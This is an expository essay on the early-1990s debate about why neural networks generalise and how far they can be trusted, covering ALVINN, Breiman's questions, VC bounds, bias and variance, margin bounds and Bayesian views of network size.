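# The 1990s Questions about the Reliability and Understanding of Neural Networks, and Why They Stayed Open

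## What was asked about neural networks in the early 1990s

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples of the task. Around 1990 researchers were training such programs to read handwritten digits, recognise speech sounds, judge loan applications and steer a van. The results were often good, but the theory of the time could not explain them. Statisticians and physicists wanted to understand why the method worked. Engineers and safety assessors, among them Lloyd's Register, a British society that certifies ships and industrial plant, wanted to know when people could depend on it. Many of these questions were still open in 2026, when networks were vastly larger. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory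 to arrive but call present understanding "primitive".

### A network of about 1990

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is a useful example because it was small and did a real job. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevy van. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the version of about 1990. A video camera films the road, and the program reduces each picture to a grid of 30 by 32 points. The brightness of each point is one input, for a total of 960. Every input feeds each of 5 hidden units (the name means only that they are between input and output), and every hidden unit feeds each of 30 output units. The outputs form a row from sharp left to sharp right, with "straight ahead" in the middle.

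A hidden unit only multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds the products, and passes the sum through a curve that keeps the result within fixed limits. With one weight for each connection, the network has 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights. For each picture, the output units show a hill of activity somewhere along the row, and the van steers towards the centre of the hill.

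The weights start at random values, so an untrained network steers at random. Training needs pairs: a picture x and the right answer y, which for ALVINN was the direction in which a human driver was steering at that moment. Writing f(x; w) for the network's answer with weights w, the usual measure of how wrong the network is, as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set it out, is the sum of squared errors over the examples:

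E(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

Backpropagation works backwards from the outputs and computes, for every weight, how much E would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Then the procedure starts again with the new weights. Nothing in the rule refers to roads, or to any other subject.

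ALVINN's network was trained by the computer while a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the pictures would never show the view from a van that had drifted to one side. Pomerleau therefore had the program shift and rotate each picture to make 14 more, with the steering direction corrected to match. The 15 pictures replaced 15 old ones in a store of 200, and backpropagation then adjusted the weights once on the whole store. About 50 such rounds were enough. The trained network handled 25 pictures a second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. According to the description of Pomerleau's *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1993), a later run covered 21.2 miles of highway in traffic without interruption. The description calls ALVINN "arguably the world's most famous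 neural net application".

### Fitting and overfitting

Backpropagation lowers the training error, which is the error on the examples used to set the network's weights. Users care about the test error, which is the error on examples the network has not seen. A network generalises when it performs about as well on new examples as on the old ones. The first ALVINN, presented at a conference in 1988, was trained on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that on new drawings the network chose a direction within two output units of the correct one about 90% of the time.

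A network overfits when it learns chance features of its training examples and its test error rises as a result. Pomerleau foresaw a case of this. If training ended on a long straight stretch of road, the latest pictures would all be paired with steering straight ahead, and the weights would drift towards that response on any road. To prevent this, his program replaced the stored pictures whose steering directions were closest to those of the new ones, so that older pictures of bends stayed in the store during a straight stretch.

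The risk of overfitting depends on capacity, which is how many different patterns of answers a class of networks can fit. A straight line has little capacity and misses most scattered points, while a very flexible curve can pass through all of them but may take any value between them. A task with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no answer has 128 possible inputs. If a learner trains on 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ different rules, about 2 × 10¹⁹, agree with every training example and differ only on the other 64. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show that a learner that picks among those rules at random predicts no better than chance. Zero training error alone is therefore not evidence that a learner will predict well on new inputs.

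### Four questions about understanding

Leo Breiman, a statistician and co-inventor of the decision-tree method CART, listed several puzzles about understanding neural networks in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (1995), which he wrote after reviewing submissions to the field's main annual conference. He asked why networks with very many weights do not overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, why backpropagation does not end in a poor local minimum, and when to stop training and keep the weights reached so far. He complained of "conflicting stories" on every item. Mingard and colleagues reprint the list and find it still relevant 28 years later.

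The first question runs against ordinary statistical experience. Physicists like to repeat a remark attributed to John von Neumann, "With four parameters I can fit an elephant", and a parameter here is the same thing as a weight. Geman and colleagues gave the sober version: methods that estimate very many parameters need prohibitively large training sets before their answers settle down. Yet the first ALVINN had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, hence about 36,600 weights, or some thirty for each of its 1,200 training pictures. By the usual definition it was overparameterised, with more weights than examples, and it drove. (Each picture did carry 46 target values, so the imbalance is smaller than it looks.)

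*Neural Network Applications*, a survey by Wiggins, Engquist and Looper (1992) for the US Air Force's personnel researchers, reports a cleaner case. In an artificial problem, a program had to sort noisy waveforms into three classes, with 300 examples for training and 5,000 for testing. The noise set a theoretical limit of 86% correct. A backpropagation network with 21 inputs and two small hidden layers, which had 477 weights (found by multiplying the layer sizes), got 81.6% of the test examples right. The experimenters then added 19 inputs of pure noise and enlarged the hidden layers, which raised the count to 1,860 weights, with the same number of training examples. The network scored 80.5%, which Wiggins and colleagues consider statistically indistinguishable from the first score. Another method in the same test, K-means, fell from 82% to 53%. This is the kind of result that Breiman had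 in mind, although one artificial data set proves little about networks in general.

The number of weights in a network may be a misleading count, which is the idea behind the effective number of parameters, the number of weights or combinations of weights that the data determine. If two weights matter only through their sum, the data determine only one number. If a weight can take almost any value without changing the answers, it hardly counts. ALVINN's history suggests that it had many more weights than it needed, since Pomerleau went from 29 hidden units to 5 and the smaller network drove faster and on more kinds of road. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, describe a version with 4 hidden units and 3,994 weights, including those on a constant extra input to each layer. The comparison between Pomerleau's larger and smaller networks is loose, because he also removed a second sensor and came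 to prefer separate networks for separate kinds of road. A statistician would also need a formula for the number of weights that matter in a large network, and a smaller network that works does not provide one.

Breiman's third question concerns the training procedure, backpropagation. The error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of all the weights. Backpropagation only moves downhill, so it cannot leave a local minimum, the bottom of a hollow, where no small change reduces the error but a better setting exists elsewhere. With thousands of weights, there was no obvious reason why the first hollow should be a good one. Some experimenters found that the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights, while many users said they hardly ever got stuck. It is hard to tell who is right in a given case because, as *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*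 (2012) notes, when training stops making progress, it is difficult to verify that the weights are near a local minimum. The procedure may instead have become too slow to find the way down.

The most practical of the four questions is when to stop training. The standard method was to set some examples aside as a validation set, measure the error on them during training, and stop when that error began to rise. In practice the validation error fluctuates, so the first rise may be a false alarm. Training for the first ALVINN followed a cruder rule and stopped when further improvement looked negligible, after 40 passes through the pictures. People who need to stop early must believe that the network will overfit if training continues, but Breiman took for granted in his opening question that it does not. In 1995 people held both beliefs, sometimes about the same networks.

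### Three questions about reliability

A driver in the Navlab had a different concern, the network's reliability, meaning how far one can depend on its individual answers in use. A good average score on test examples does not establish this. The questions about reliability were whether anything in a network's output reveals that an input is unlike its training data, whether anyone can verify the network, and whether anyone can explain its answers.

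A network such as ALVINN turns any picture into a steering direction, even a kind of picture it never saw in training. Geman and colleagues warned that such methods give "essentially unpredictable results" when they have to extrapolate, and they thought that hard perception problems were mostly extrapolation because the space of possible inputs is so large. The first ALVINN had this sort of trouble at road forks. Its output could have two peaks of activity, one for each branch, and the program took the highest point, so the steering tended to swing between them. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau (1992) wrote that networks would be far more useful if they could identify what is novel in their input, and he proposed a way to estimate how reliable each answer was.

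Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that it is fit for its intended use. An inspector of conventional road-following software could start with its parts, because each had a stated job. A programmer had decided which features of the picture mattered, written a detector for each, and written a rule that turned the detections into a steering direction. In ALVINN, as Pomerleau put it, "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". He meant this as an advantage, and it was one, because half an hour of training produced a road follower about as good as one that had taken his colleagues many months. But the inspector had 4,950 numbers and no statement of what any of them was for. Nor could the inspector try every input, because even if each of the 960 points in the picture could only be black or white, there would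 be about 10²⁸⁹ possible pictures.

Wiggins and colleagues observed that the theoretical results of 1992 did not cover generalisation or whether training finds the best possible weights, so tests on examples were the only source of information about either. They were thinking of personnel records, where a wrong prediction about who will re-enlist is an inconvenience, but the same lack of theory is much more serious in a vehicle or a chemical plant.

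Early work on the third question, whether people can explain what a network does, was more encouraging. Pomerleau drew the weights of individual hidden units as pictures and could often interpret them. In a network trained on roads of one fixed width, a typical unit responded to a whole road in one to three positions. When the training roads varied in width, a typical unit responded to a single edge, and other units handled the opposite edge.

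Examining the hidden units in this way explained one real failure. Pomerleau had trained a network to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. The network had only weak detectors for the road and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. No test in the original direction would have revealed this. Pomerleau, who had designed the network, found the explanation after the van had swerved, and he had only five hidden units to examine.

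### From thousands of weights to trillions

The networks that all these questions were about then changed. In the late 1990s, much machine learning research turned to other methods, such as support vector machines, for reasons that people still dispute. Support vector machines are kernel methods, which can also have a very high capacity, although counting their parameters usually makes no sense. Interest in networks returned from 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues at the University of Toronto showed how to train a network with several hidden layers one layer at a time. In 2012, a deep network from the same university won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) described the most successful networks as "enormous", and large enough to reproduce their training data completely. Large language models, which are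 deep networks trained on text, came next.

According to Simon and colleagues, classical learning theory gave clean guarantees for simple models with few parameters. Deep networks were neither simple nor small, and they generalised better than those guarantees could explain. The newest networks are larger still. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which People's Daily (2026) described in *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* as the largest open model in the world at the time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral published the model's weights in October.

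| Date | Network | Weights | Compared with the ALVINN of about 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | First ALVINN | about 36,600 | 7 times |
| about 1990 | ALVINN with 5 hidden units | 4,950 | 1 |
| late 1990s | Support vector machines and other kernel methods | no comparable count | – |
| 2017 | Successful deep networks | many millions | thousands of times |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 570 million times |
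| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | about 200 million times |

*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports that the number of parameters is by itself a poor guide to how many examples a network can fit, because the data and nearly every part of the training procedure also affect it. The count alone therefore doesn't support a Moonshot representative's claim to People's Daily that more parameters mean a higher ceiling on what a model can do. Nor does it justify treating a large count as a warning, as a statistician in 1992 would have done.

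## The view that a network must be small for its data

In 1990 there were good statistical reasons to distrust large networks, since a network with thousands of weights may have a low training error only because of its capacity. Calculating how many examples are enough requires a measure of capacity and a theorem that connects it with test error. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had been developing both since about 1971, and in the late 1980s other researchers began to apply their theory to networks.

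### The VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures the capacity of any class of rules that answer yes or no. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, define the VC dimension as the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

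A straight line in the plane gives a rule that labels points on one side yes and points on the other side no. Three points at the corners of a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible labellings. If all three labels agree, any line that misses the triangle can produce them. In the other six labellings, one point differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them. Lines can therefore produce all eight labellings, which means that they shatter the three points.

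For any four points, there is a yes-or-no labeling that no line can separate. If the points are the corners of a convex four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. If one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate that point from the others. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. For flat boundaries in a space of n dimensions it is n + 1, as Vapnik notes in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. A single unit with n inputs has n weights and a threshold, so in this simple case the VC dimension equals the count of adjustable numbers.

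Once there are more points than the VC dimension, the number of labellings a class can produce grows quite slowly. Baum and Haussler use Sauer's theorem that a class with VC dimension k can label m points in at most (em/k)ᵏ ways, where m is larger than k and e is about 2.718. Lines can therefore produce at most about 744,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points. If a line still matches the labels of all 100 training examples, luck is an unlikely explanation. A class that could produce all 10³⁰ labellings would match any labels, so a perfect score on the training examples would not be evidence of learning.

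### A guarantee for every rule at once

For a rule chosen in advance, the error on a large random sample is close to the true error, just as a large opinion poll comes close to the vote. But training chooses a rule because it does well on the sample, and with enough rules to pick from, some will do well by accident. The sample error therefore has to be close to the true error for every rule in the class at once, a condition called uniform convergence. Vapnik stresses that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for minimising training error to lead to the best rule in the class as examples accumulate.

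His bound has this form. With probability at least 1 − η, for every setting w of the weights,

P(w) < ν(w) + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) − ln η] / m )

Here P(w) is the probability that the rule gets a new example wrong, and ν(w) is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong. The number of training examples is m, and h is the VC dimension of the class. The user chooses η, the accepted risk that an unrepresentative sample makes the guarantee fail. The square root allows for the rule having been chosen by its results on the training examples. The guarantee applies to any source of examples, as long as all examples come from it independently.

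For lines in the plane, with h = 3 and η = 0.05, the allowance is 16 percentage points at 1,000 examples and just under 6 points at 10,000. With h = 1,000 and 1,000 examples, it is 130 points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, a perfect training score then guarantees nothing, which is the statistician's suspicion stated exactly as a theorem.

### Ten examples for every weight

To apply the theory to networks, Baum and Haussler needed the networks' VC dimension. They studied networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1 depending on whether the weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. The first unit can divide m examples in only a limited number of ways. For each of these, the next unit's inputs are fixed, so it too can divide the examples in only a limited number of ways. Multiplying these limits together for all the units gives an upper limit on the number of labellings the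 whole network can produce. They derived from this that a network with N units and W weights, thresholds included, has a VC dimension below 2W log₂(eN), so capacity grows at most slightly faster than the number of weights.

They then put this limit into a version of the uniform convergence bound that is tighter when errors are rare. Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate on new examples. Suppose that the number of training examples is at least

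m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

and that training finds weights that classify at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of them correctly. The network will then, almost certainly, be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new examples. The remaining doubt is at most 8e^(−1.5W), which is below three in a million for a network with only ten weights.

Baum and Haussler also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any training method that uses fewer than roughly W/ε examples will fail a fixed fraction of the time on some sources of examples. This is because the inputs may come from a set that the network shatters, meaning it can label them in every possible way. The labels of the training examples then carry no information about the labels of the other inputs. The task with 128 possible inputs in the previous section had the same difficulty.

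Without the constants and logarithms, both results reduce to the rule that the number of examples should be about W/ε. For 90% accuracy, this means ten examples for each weight. Bernard Widrow, an engineer who had worked on trainable networks since about 1960, had already suggested that figure, and Baum and Haussler thought it "appears to work fairly well in practice". A large network can need fewer examples than this if training sets most of its weights to zero. The number needed then depends mainly on the weights that remain, even if nobody knew beforehand which ones they would be.

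### A test case from the post office

In the same year, Yann LeCun, Bernhard Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten US zip codes. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), they tried to keep the number of weights low, citing Baum and Haussler as a reason.

The network receives a picture of one digit as a grid of 16 by 16 points. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 points. The units form 12 groups of 64, and all the units in a group use the same 25 weights, so each group detects one kind of mark anywhere in the picture. The second hidden layer works in a similar way, and two fully connected layers follow. Because units share weights, the network's 64,660 connections depend on only 9,760 free parameters.

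LeCun and colleagues trained the network on 7,291 digits from letters that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. After 23 passes, it got 10 of these wrong (0.14%). On 2,007 other digits, it got 102 wrong (5.0%). The team considered this about as good as any digit reader of the time, but the network had more weights than training examples. The table shows how many examples it should have needed for a 5% error rate.

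| Calculation | Examples needed | Compared with the 7,291 used |
|---|---|---|
| W/ε, counting 9,760 free weights | 195,200 | 27 times |
| W/ε, counting all 64,660 connections | about 1.3 million | 177 times |
| Baum and Haussler's full bound, with 9,760 weights and 1,000 units | about 84 million | 11,500 times |

Read the other way round, 7,291 examples and 9,760 weights give an error rate of W/m = 134%, which is no guarantee at all.

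The comparison is not quite fair, because Baum and Haussler's proof covers threshold units with a single yes-or-no output, while the zip-code network had smooth units, shared weights and ten outputs. Baum and Haussler also called their constant of 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and expected the true constants to be closer to 1. The first row of the table already allows for this and is still off by a factor of 27. The network's success does not contradict the theorem, because the upper bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, and the lower bound applies to the worst source of examples. Handwritten digits may be much easier to learn from. But an engineer who treated the rule of thumb as a requirement would not have built this network.

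LeCun and colleagues thought that weight sharing had worked because it reduced the VC dimension, and they did not regard their result as evidence against the theory. They supported this view by comparing their network with a fully connected one with 40 hidden units and 10,690 connections, which got 8.1% of the test digits wrong. But that network had only about 10% more free weights than their 9,760 and made about 60% more errors, which is a lot to explain by a difference in number. It also fitted the training set less well, with 1.6% wrong, so some of its errors were not due to overfitting. When the team tried networks with fewer groups of units, the results got worse. The comparison is better evidence that the arrangement of the weights suited images than that their number was suitably small.

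Vapnik, who later helped to invent the support vector machine, worked in the same laboratory and drew a more careful lesson. If a network's capacity is too large for its data, the designer should look for the best compromise between training error and the allowance in the bound. His method, structural risk minimisation, arranges the possible rules in nested classes of growing capacity, finds the lowest training error in each class, and selects the class with the smallest sum of training error and allowance. The designer can order the classes by the number of hidden units, the limit on the size of the weights, or the amount of blurring applied to the input pictures.

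He reports results on handwritten and printed postal digits, with 9,709 for training and 2,007 for testing. A network trained only to minimise its training error got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. With the same architecture, a training method that included a form of weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered this to 4.1%, and smoothing the inputs lowered it to 3.95%. A method that fitted separate rules to different regions of the input space reached 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people. The improvements support the idea that capacity matters, but they also show that one can control it without removing weights, which weakens the case for small networks in particular.

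### Bias and variance

Statisticians also had an argument that does not depend on the worst case. Geman and colleagues set it out for networks trained to minimise squared error. Let g(x) be the average correct answer for an input x. A network trained on a set of examples D gives the answer f(x; D), and a different training set would have produced a different answer. Write f̄(x) for the average of these answers over all training sets of the same size. The error of one network can then be split in two:

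f − g = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g)

Now square both sides and average over the training sets. The cross term, 2(f − f̄)(f̄ − g), disappears, because f̄ − g is the same for every training set and the deviations of f from its own average cancel out. What remains is

average of (f − g)² = average of (f − f̄)² + (f̄ − g)²

The average of (f − f̄)² is the variance, which measures how much the answer depends on the particular examples in the training set. The other term is the square of the bias, the error that remains after averaging the answers over all possible training sets. If the correct answers are noisy, the noise adds prediction error that no method can remove.

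Suppose three steering networks, each trained on a different drive, are given the same picture and steer 4, 6 and 8 degrees to the right. The correct angle is 5 degrees. Their average is 6, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. The squared bias and variance add up to about 3.67, which equals the average squared error, (1 + 1 + 9)/3.

A method that ignores its data has no variance but usually has a large bias. A curve drawn through every noisy data point has no bias at those points, but its variance there is as large as the noise. Between these extremes, a designer can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. In a network, the number of hidden units controls this tradeoff. A network with one hidden unit can't represent most functions, while one with very many can pass through all the data and reproduce the noise. Bias and variance can both go to zero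 if the network grows slowly as the training set grows. Geman and colleagues accepted this but thought it was little help to someone with a fixed number of examples.

They tried the idea on an artificial task with two inputs. A wavy curve divided a rectangle into an upper and a lower class, and each training set had 50 points from each class. In a harder version, they moved each point at random before deciding its class, so the classes overlapped near the curve. They compared networks with two older methods, one of which, nearest neighbours, predicts from the most similar training examples. In these experiments, adding hidden units increased the variance, as expected.

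Geman and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and found "a somewhat more complex picture". The number of hidden units did not control bias and variance as simply as the argument suggests. One possible reason they give is that stopping training before it has fully minimised the error may keep the variance lower than one would expect from the network's size. This concession is important because backpropagation on a real task often does stop early, so a network's flexibility in practice depends on the length of training as well as the number of weights.

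Despite this concession, Geman and colleagues still thought the networks of the day were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception. They did not object to flexible methods in general. One of their examples is a foundry problem at General Motors, where engineers had recorded 80 variables, such as temperatures and pressures, for 470 engine castings. No single variable predicted which castings would fail, but the decision-tree method CART found combinations that did, and the plant's scrap rate fell by more than 75%. Geman and colleagues counted this, like assessing loan applications, among the relatively easy tasks.

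They thought perception was harder because it was mostly extrapolation. A network with few built-in assumptions has low bias, so it must have high variance, and only an enormous number of examples can reduce that variance. Faster computers would not fix the shortage of examples. The alternative was to build the right assumptions into the network or into how the data are presented to it. They wrote that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train," and they believed that finding the right assumptions was the real scientific problem.

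The zip-code network fits this part of their argument well. Its shared weights build in the assumption that a stroke is the same wherever it appears, which is true of handwriting. Their pessimism about general-purpose learning depended more on circumstances. It was reasonable in 1992, before anyone could collect millions of labelled pictures from the internet.

### Better than the worst case

An obvious way to test the VC theory is to train networks on increasing numbers of examples and see whether their test error falls as predicted. Cohn and Tesauro (1990), in *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, did this for a variety of simple functions and measured how well the networks generalised on average. According to the worst-case bound, the error should shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. In some cases it did, and even the constant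 of proportionality was closely related to the one in the bound. In others the error fell exponentially with m.

The difference is large. Suppose the error is 10% at some number of examples. If it falls as 1/m, twice as many examples bring it to 5% and four times as many to 2.5%. If it falls exponentially, the same increases bring it to 1% and 0.01%. The worst-case formula would be about right in the 1/m cases, but a designer who relied on it in the exponential cases would ask for far too much data.

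These experiments used simple functions, so they do not show what happens with speech or handwriting. Some of the networks learned at the rate the VC bound gives, though not all did, so the bound is not merely an artefact of cautious mathematics. It cannot distinguish easy tasks from hard ones because it is the same for every source of examples.

The bound also leaves out the training method. It covers every setting of the weights equally, including settings that backpropagation would never reach. This makes the guarantee general, but if backpropagation favours some kinds of rule, the VC dimension does not reflect it. The theory of the time offered little on this point. In *Perspectives of Current Research about the Complexity of Learning on Neural Nets*, Maass considered a model in which a learner predicts one example after another and the theorist counts the mistakes. He reported limits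 on the number of mistakes for a single threshold unit, but he knew of no results in computational learning theory for backpropagation, which had been far more successful in applications.

### The size of the weights

Peter Bartlett, at the Australian National University, found a way to keep the guarantees of generalization without counting the weights. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...* (1996), he started from the observation that networks often do well with far fewer training examples than weights, so the VC bounds "seem loose".

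He noticed that the standard theory discards information by recording only whether the network gets each training example right. A network trained for a yes-or-no task outputs a number whose sign is the answer. Minimising the squared error pushes this number towards +1 or −1, so most training examples end up on the correct side by a clear margin. For example, if the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have an output that has the wrong sign or is within 0.5 of zero.

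Bartlett therefore replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which takes the margin into account. A network shatters a set of points at scale γ if it can produce every labelling of them with each output on the correct side of a threshold by at least γ, where the threshold may differ from point to point. His theorem limits the test error to the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by less than γ, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension and the number of examples.

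The fat-shattering dimension can be small even in a very large network. Bartlett considered networks in which the magnitudes of the weights into any one unit add up to no more than A. For a network with ℓ layers of weights and n inputs, each between −B and B, the dimension is at most of the order of

B² (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) log n / γ^(2ℓ)

where c is a constant, and some logarithmic factors are left out. The number of hidden units does not appear. Networks with two layers, a limit on the size of their weights and no limit on their number can even have an infinite VC dimension, and the guarantee still applies.

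Intuitively, a smooth unit responds almost in proportion to its input when that input is small, and its response curves only when the input is large. Small weights keep all the units in the nearly straight part of their range, so the whole network behaves much like a linear rule, which has a low capacity. This also gave a reason for two tricks that practitioners already used. Weight decay keeps the weights small directly, and early stopping does so because the weights start small and need time to grow.

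Bartlett's theorem answers part of Breiman's first question, why networks with very many weights do not overfit, by showing that more weights need not mean more capacity. But Bartlett offered this only as "a plausible explanation". It depends on successful networks having small weights, and the paper contains no measurements of those weights. The theorem's numerical guarantees are also no better than those of the older theory. With the 7,291 examples of the zip-code network and the same 5% risk as before, the allowance is about 30 percentage points even if the fat-shattering dimension is only 1, while the network's actual test error was 5%.

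The limit on the dimension rises much faster with A in deeper networks. In a network with two layers of weights, the exponent ℓ(ℓ+1) is 6, so doubling A multiplies the limit by 64. With ten layers the exponent is 110, and the same doubling multiplies the limit by about 10³³. Researchers later proved bounds for deep networks that grow more slowly. Many of these multiply together one number for each layer, which measures how much the layer can stretch the differences between its inputs. Such a bound can stay small even when the layers are very wide, unlike a bound based on the number of weights. But ten layers that can each double a difference still contribute a factor of 1,024, and for deep networks in practical use these bounds have usually come out above 100%. Such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a useful guarantee cannot cover every setting of their weights and has to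 depend on the weights that training finds.

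## The view that average-case theory explains generalisation

VC theory bounds the error of even the worst network that could have fitted the training data. Around 1990, Bayesian statisticians and statistical physicists asked how a typical one behaves. To define "typical", they assigned every setting of the weights a probability before seeing any data, called the prior. In the task with 128 possible inputs, picking at random among the rules that fit was no better than chance because all rules were equally likely beforehand. If the prior favours some rules and the true one is among them, a typical rule that fits the examples may predict well, even though many bad rules fit too.

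### The evidence for a model

David MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, applied this idea to ordinary networks. Training with weight decay minimises

M(w) = βE_D(w) + αE_W(w),

where E_D is half the sum of squared errors and E_W is half the sum of squared weights. The constants α and β set the relative importance of the two. Suppose that the noise in the data has a normal distribution with variance 1/β, and that before training each weight has a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/α. The weights that minimise M are then the most probable weights given the data. An engineer who chooses a strength of weight decay has therefore chosen a prior, perhaps without knowing it.

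The same reasoning can compare whole models, such as a network with eight hidden units and one with twelve. MacKay ranks them by their evidence, which is the probability that a model with weights drawn at random from its prior would produce the observed data D:

P(D | model) = ∫ P(D | w, model) P(w | model) dw

A flexible model can produce many data sets, so it assigns little probability to each. A simpler model that can also produce the observed data usually assigns them a higher probability.

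MacKay approximates the integral by the height of its peak times the peak's width. The evidence is then the probability of the data under the best-fitting weights, multiplied by a number that is at most one, called the Occam factor. For a single weight, this factor is the range of plausible values after training divided by the range before. If the data narrow a weight's range from 10 to 0.1, the factor is 0.01, so including that weight raises the evidence only if it makes the data more than 100 times as probable under the best fit. If the data don't narrow the range at all, the factor is 1 and including the weight doesn't lower the evidence.

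### The effective number of parameters

This calculation also gives the formula that Breiman's second question called for. Near the best-fitting weights, the error on the data rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let λ be the curvature of βE_D in one direction, so that a large λ means a steep rise. The effective number of parameters is the sum over all directions

γ = Σ λ/(λ + α)

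Each term is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the data, rather than the prior, determine the weights in that direction. For a network with three weights, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, and α = 1, the terms are 100/101 (about 0.99), 1/2, and 0.01/1.01 (about 0.01). They add up to 1.5, so this three-weight network has 1.5 effective parameters.

The effective number depends on the training set as well as the network. With 100 times as many examples of the same kind, the curvatures would be about 10,000, 100 and 1, and the effective number would rise to about 2.5. Stronger weight decay lowers it. With the original curvatures and α = 100, it is about 0.5.

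The formula also lets a program adjust the weight decay during training without setting aside a validation set, because twice αE_W equals γ at the most probable value of α.

MacKay tested the evidence on a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error. The evidence, computed from the training data alone, matched the test error very well. But the match was much poorer when he made all the weights decay at the same rate, which did not suit the problem. The method therefore depends on a sensible prior, and a test on one problem does not show how often an engineer will have such a prior. MacKay admitted that a theoretical connection between the evidence and the test error was "not yet established".

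The rival worst-case theory contained a hint of such a connection. Guyon, Vapnik and their colleagues had been using an empirical formula for test error that included an "effective VC dimension", which was the same quantity as γ, MacKay's effective number of parameters. MacKay found that, under certain assumptions about the curvatures, the penalty for complexity had the same form in both theories, proportional to γ log(N/γ) + γ for N examples. Guyon told him that the constants her group had found by experiment were close to the Bayesian ones.

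### Networks of infinite width

MacKay still used the evidence to choose how many hidden units a network should have. Radford Neal, at the University of Toronto, argued that there was no statistical need to limit the number. His argument, which Neal set out in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), starts from a network with one hidden layer of H units and random weights. Its output for an input x is

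f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H h_H(x),

where hⱼ(x) is the response of hidden unit j and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. The output weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/H, so they shrink as the network widens and the total stays about the same size. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent terms has a nearly normal distribution. The same is true of the outputs for several inputs taken together. In the limit of infinite width, the random network is therefore a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution.

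It remains to specify the covariance between outputs. For inputs x and x′ it is σ² times the average of h(x)h(x′) over the random weights of a hidden unit, and it measures how similar the two inputs are to the network. Suppose the outputs for two pictures each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If the correct output for the first picture is 2 and there is no noise, the best prediction for the second is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Although the network has infinitely many weights, one example makes its prediction for a similar picture more certain, but would have little effect on its prediction for a very different one.

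Neal concluded that a Bayesian need not restrict the size of a network to avoid overfitting if the prior is suitable. He also reported experiments in which large networks did well on small data sets. His limit theorem did not give the covariance in a usable form. In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Williams (1996) supplied one for each of two common kinds of hidden unit. Computing an infinite network's predictions from n examples then took computation proportional to n³. Williams noted that, paradoxically, infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones.

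This answers Breiman's first question for a procedure that few engineers used. Neal's predictions average over all weight settings in proportion to their probability given the data, while backpropagation finds a single setting. The result makes it less surprising that backpropagation works in large networks, but does not prove that it will.

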